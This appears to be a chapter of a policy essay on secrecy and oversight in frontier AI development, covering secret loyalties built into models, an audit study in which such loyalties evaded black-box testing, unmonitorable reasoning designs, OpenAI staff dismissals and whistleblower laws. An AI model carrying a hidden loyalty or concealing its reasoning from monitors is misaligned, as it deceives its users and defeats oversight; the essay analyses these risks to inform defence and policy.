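### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group while appearing to work normally for everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, discusses the danger. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and attempts sometimes fail because too many refuse. If AI systems could do the same jobs, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

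Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. An institution's head could openly make its AI systems obey him alone, a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, or somebody could build a secret loyalty into widely used systems. A secret loyalty might affect many institutions at once. A government and an army could both buy a model that passed their tests, without knowing that it would favour the head of the company that made it. The model might also pass the loyalty on to a successor it helped to train.

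The technical work resembles the model subversion that an outside saboteur might attempt, but a leader can authorise the change, so controls that look for unauthorised changes to a model would not detect it.

Suppose each person who can examine a model's training data has a 20% chance of noticing the change and reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 36% if two people can examine the data and 89% if ten can. The leader can also choose two loyal people much more easily than ten. Giving few people access therefore has a real security disadvantage, and compartments create the same problem in a large company. The reports also have to reach someone the leader doesn't control.

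Forethought argues that merging Western AI projects into one would probably let the combined project install secret loyalties with less risk of discovery, because competing developers have both the expertise and a motive to expose one another's misconduct. The merged project could adopt checks and balances, but Forethought doubts they would be as robust as real competition, because the project could abandon them later. This risk is the main reason Forethought tentatively thinks a merger would do more harm than good.

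Testing a model from the outside is a poor substitute for seeing how the developer trained it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a secret loyalty. Testers who could only talk to the models mostly missed it, while a check of the training data found the suspicious examples. The models were much weaker than frontier systems, so this doesn't show how well either method would work on those. But it suggests that an auditor needs to see some of the material that a secretive company guards most closely.

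A bigger team is safer in some ways, but it is more likely to include somebody who would secretly train the model to be loyal to himself or to a foreign government. A company can limit both this risk and the risk from its leaders by letting few people change the training data and many more inspect it, though everyone who inspects the data can also leak it.

### Earlier arguments about openness

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped start the open-source project OpenCog in 2008, wanted AGI developers to work in the open. He thought this would speed up developers willing to let others examine their work for dangers, even though careless developers could also use the published ideas. Working in the open would address Kokotajlo's worry about small groups of judges, since anyone could be a judge. But if a developer published a frontier model's weights and someone then found a dangerous fault,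 the developer could not take back the copies.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined the question more cautiously in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He treated openness about source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He worried most that openness could make a race closer, so that the leading team could no longer slow down for safety without losing its lead. But he thought openness might also make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits.

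Bostrom favoured partial openness that would let outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. Kokotajlo has come to a fairly similar view. Disclosing a project's capabilities is harder to judge by Bostrom's reasoning, because it lets the public prepare but also lets rivals see where they stand.

Joshua Fox, a writer on AI risk, wanted to use the threat of exposure against secret projects. In 2013, soon after Snowden's leak, he suggested that AI researchers sign a pledge to fight unsafe AGI development, if necessary by revealing it to the public. He was more interested in how managers would react to the threat of leaks than in the leaks themselves. If managers couldn't trust researchers to keep secrets, they would add two-person rules and stricter vetting, which would slow the project down.

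Critics quickly pointed out that a secretive employer would avoid hiring anyone who had signed, and that the pledge could provide it with a list of names. The project would then have fewer people who worried about safety, and its staff would be less likely to object. Others doubted that people could predict how they would behave years later, or feared that an exposed government project would speed up and become more secretive.

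The objection about hiring seems decisive against a public pledge. It is weaker against a general expectation that some employees will speak up, because an employer can't screen out people who haven't identified themselves and may not yet know they would do so. But Fox's added burdens would fall on careful projects as well as careless ones, and many researchers would probably consider their own project careful. One critic suggested an alternative that employers can't use to filter applicants, in which people who would never work on AGI promise money to anyone who suffers for exposing its dangers.

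### What rivals would learn from partial disclosure

As a compromise, Kokotajlo proposes that a company publish what its newest systems can do and why it thinks they are safe, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. Once its systems passed certain tests, the company would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. It would publish a safety case, an argument that its work isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it online without approval. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally.

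The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of disclosure offers outsiders and rivals.

| What the company shares | What outsiders can judge | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | How capable the newest system is | That such results are possible, and how far behind they are |
| Safety case | Whether the company's reasoning holds up | Which problems it has met and how it deals with them |
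| Monitored use of a model | How the model behaves | Possibly enough answers to train a model of their own |
| Architecture and training methods | Some of the reasons for that behaviour | Much of what they need to build something similar |

Test results probably reveal the least about methods, but they still help a rival choose where to spend its money. A detailed safety case may reveal more than its writers intend. Soviet managers used even the heavily edited Smyth Report as a checklist. A safety case that explained why one type of training had failed could help a competitor avoid the same mistake.

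A group of 10,000 researchers would have to use the model through an interface. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, someone would almost certainly leak anything that all of them could read. With an interface, the company can limit how many questions each person asks, which makes it harder to collect enough answers for distillation. The company can't easily tell a researcher who tests a model's dangerous abilities from one who wants to use them, but 10,000 vetted people are easier to watch than the general public.

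Giving a few auditors deeper access adds much less risk. If ten auditors join 1,000 employees who already know the methods, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 63.2% to 63.6% under the same assumption. For a team of fifty, it rises from about 5% to 6%.

Kokotajlo thinks disclosure will do less harm than a project's leaders will claim, because China will already know much of what they publish. This argument doesn't cover an American competitor that chooses not to spy or a criminal group that lacks the ability to. Nobody has measured how much the published information would speed up such rivals, which matters most when the leading project is only a few months ahead.

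The problem is harder when the safety question is about a secret method. People can monitor some of a reasoning model's thinking by reading the steps it writes out. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would do more of this reasoning without writing it down. Outsiders can't fully assess the danger of such a design unless the company describes it, but describing it could help rivals copy it.

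On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused, but said he was worried about starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Disclosing even the general direction of the work may therefore have increased the danger.

A company could publish a measure of how well people can follow its model's reasoning, and let a few auditors check the measurement against the model's design. If the model became harder to monitor, rivals would learn that it had, but not exactly why. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it has released tests for measuring how well people can follow a model's reasoning. But this arrangement depends on auditors being able to report bad results. When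 OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research work inside the company as a trial, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had been looking for the source of The Information's article. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators suspected this researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, of passing on the leak. Greenblatt denies it.

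OpenAI said at first that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing them or anyone else for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved Signal for this use, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

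Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking confidential information. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that The Information's article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had been trying to keep models' reasoning visible. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from the proposals he shared and had checked with his managers.

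Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.

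Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. It didn't, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this within minutes. She said the company told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing the email, while the spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem. If Wang's account is right, the company failed to remove access she no longer needed, which a good access control system does routinely.

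The public evidence doesn't show which side is right. OpenAI has published no details of the additional breach. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, sides mostly with the researchers but acknowledges that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for withholding them. A company that suspects a leak about its model designs also can't fully explain its evidence without risking another leak. Disappearing messages made it harder for OpenAI to check what the researchers had shared, and left the researchers without records that might have cleared them.

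Employees evidently didn't always lose their jobs for criticising OpenAI. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 employees signed a petition to slow frontier development, and in September Korbak wrote publicly that he was glad he could say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. But the three researchers were unusually important to work with outside organisations, and OpenAI could have wanted to stop that work even if it tolerated general criticism.

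OpenAI's past gives people some reason to be suspicious. Leopold Aschenbrenner shared his memo about Chinese espionage with the board, and by his own account in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the personnel department then gave him an official warning. The company later dismissed him. The memo warned about poor security, so his case shows that even an employee who wants stricter secrecy can clash with the people in charge.

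OpenAI also had reason to worry about insiders. It found the hidden recorder around the time of the dismissals, although Freedom Bunker (2026) says nothing reported so far connects the two.

A person who leaks secrets to a competitor and one who takes a safety concern to an outside expert can look alike to a security team. Both talk to outsiders about sensitive work, and both may prefer channels that the company can't read. The company can reduce the confusion by writing down what staff may tell auditors and giving staff an approved way to tell them. Korbak asked for such rules. Someone outside the chain of command would also have to judge disputed cases, because a leader accused of hiding a danger has an interest in the result.

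Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, other employees may now be more careful about raising concerns. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside organisations. As Fox's critics feared, suspicion of leaks has led a frontier project to dismiss three people who were openly worried about its safety.

### Rules in California, New York and the European Union

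California law would protect some of the conduct the researchers described, but probably not all of it. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with suitable responsibilities. It doesn't list newspapers or independent groups such as METR among the recipients.

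An employee who sues under the Act must show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider it a central problem that employees can almost never prove retaliation. Shifting the burden of proof to the company helps with this. They mention an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

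The largest developers in California must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. Directors and officers receive regular summaries, but a report that accuses one of them need not go to that person. This exception is one of the few rules that deal directly with a dishonest leader.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
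| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; a voluntary code allows five days for a serious security breach |
| Security | Developer publishes how it protects unreleased weights | Similar published plan | Developer must provide adequate protection |
| Employees | Special protection for certain safety staff | General labour law, which covers serious dangers to the public | General whistleblower law, which now covers breaches of the AI Act |

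California's definition of an incident includes theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lose its weights to a foreign state and have no duty under this Act to report the theft immediately. The EU's voluntary code treats the theft itself as a serious breach. Reporting also depends on the company noticing the theft.

The Californian Act covers models that the public hasn't seen. The largest developers must regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office can keep these summaries confidential, and companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. So a few officials may learn about a hidden model while the public doesn't. It is less clear how far the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally and never puts on the European market.

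Unlike California's Act, European whistleblower law can protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. But it applies to reports of breaches of EU law, and an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to use.

### Federal proposals in the United States

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, as *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December. Ordinary whistleblower laws often cover only breaches of existing law, so they may not protect people who report a danger that Congress hasn't yet made illegal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap and about confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking.

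Kokotajlo was one of them. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although he risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million. The company backed down after press coverage. Few employees would risk that much money, and the law offered him little help.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report illegal conduct, a company's failure to respond to a specific danger, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal the company's technology. A warning like Aschenbrenner's could qualify. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

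Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers of the largest models publish information about them, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. It would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

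Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Automation of this kind is close to the secret development Kokotajlo fears. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which should improve the bill's chances, though President Trump could still veto it.

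A Senate bill, S. 5601, deals with security more directly but would apply only to large Pentagon suppliers. They would have to describe their staff vetting, access controls and protection of model weights, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) says the incidents they would have to disclose include theft, sabotage and manipulation of models. A secret loyalty would presumably count as manipulation, but if a company's chief executive had ordered it, that same company would be responsible for reporting it.
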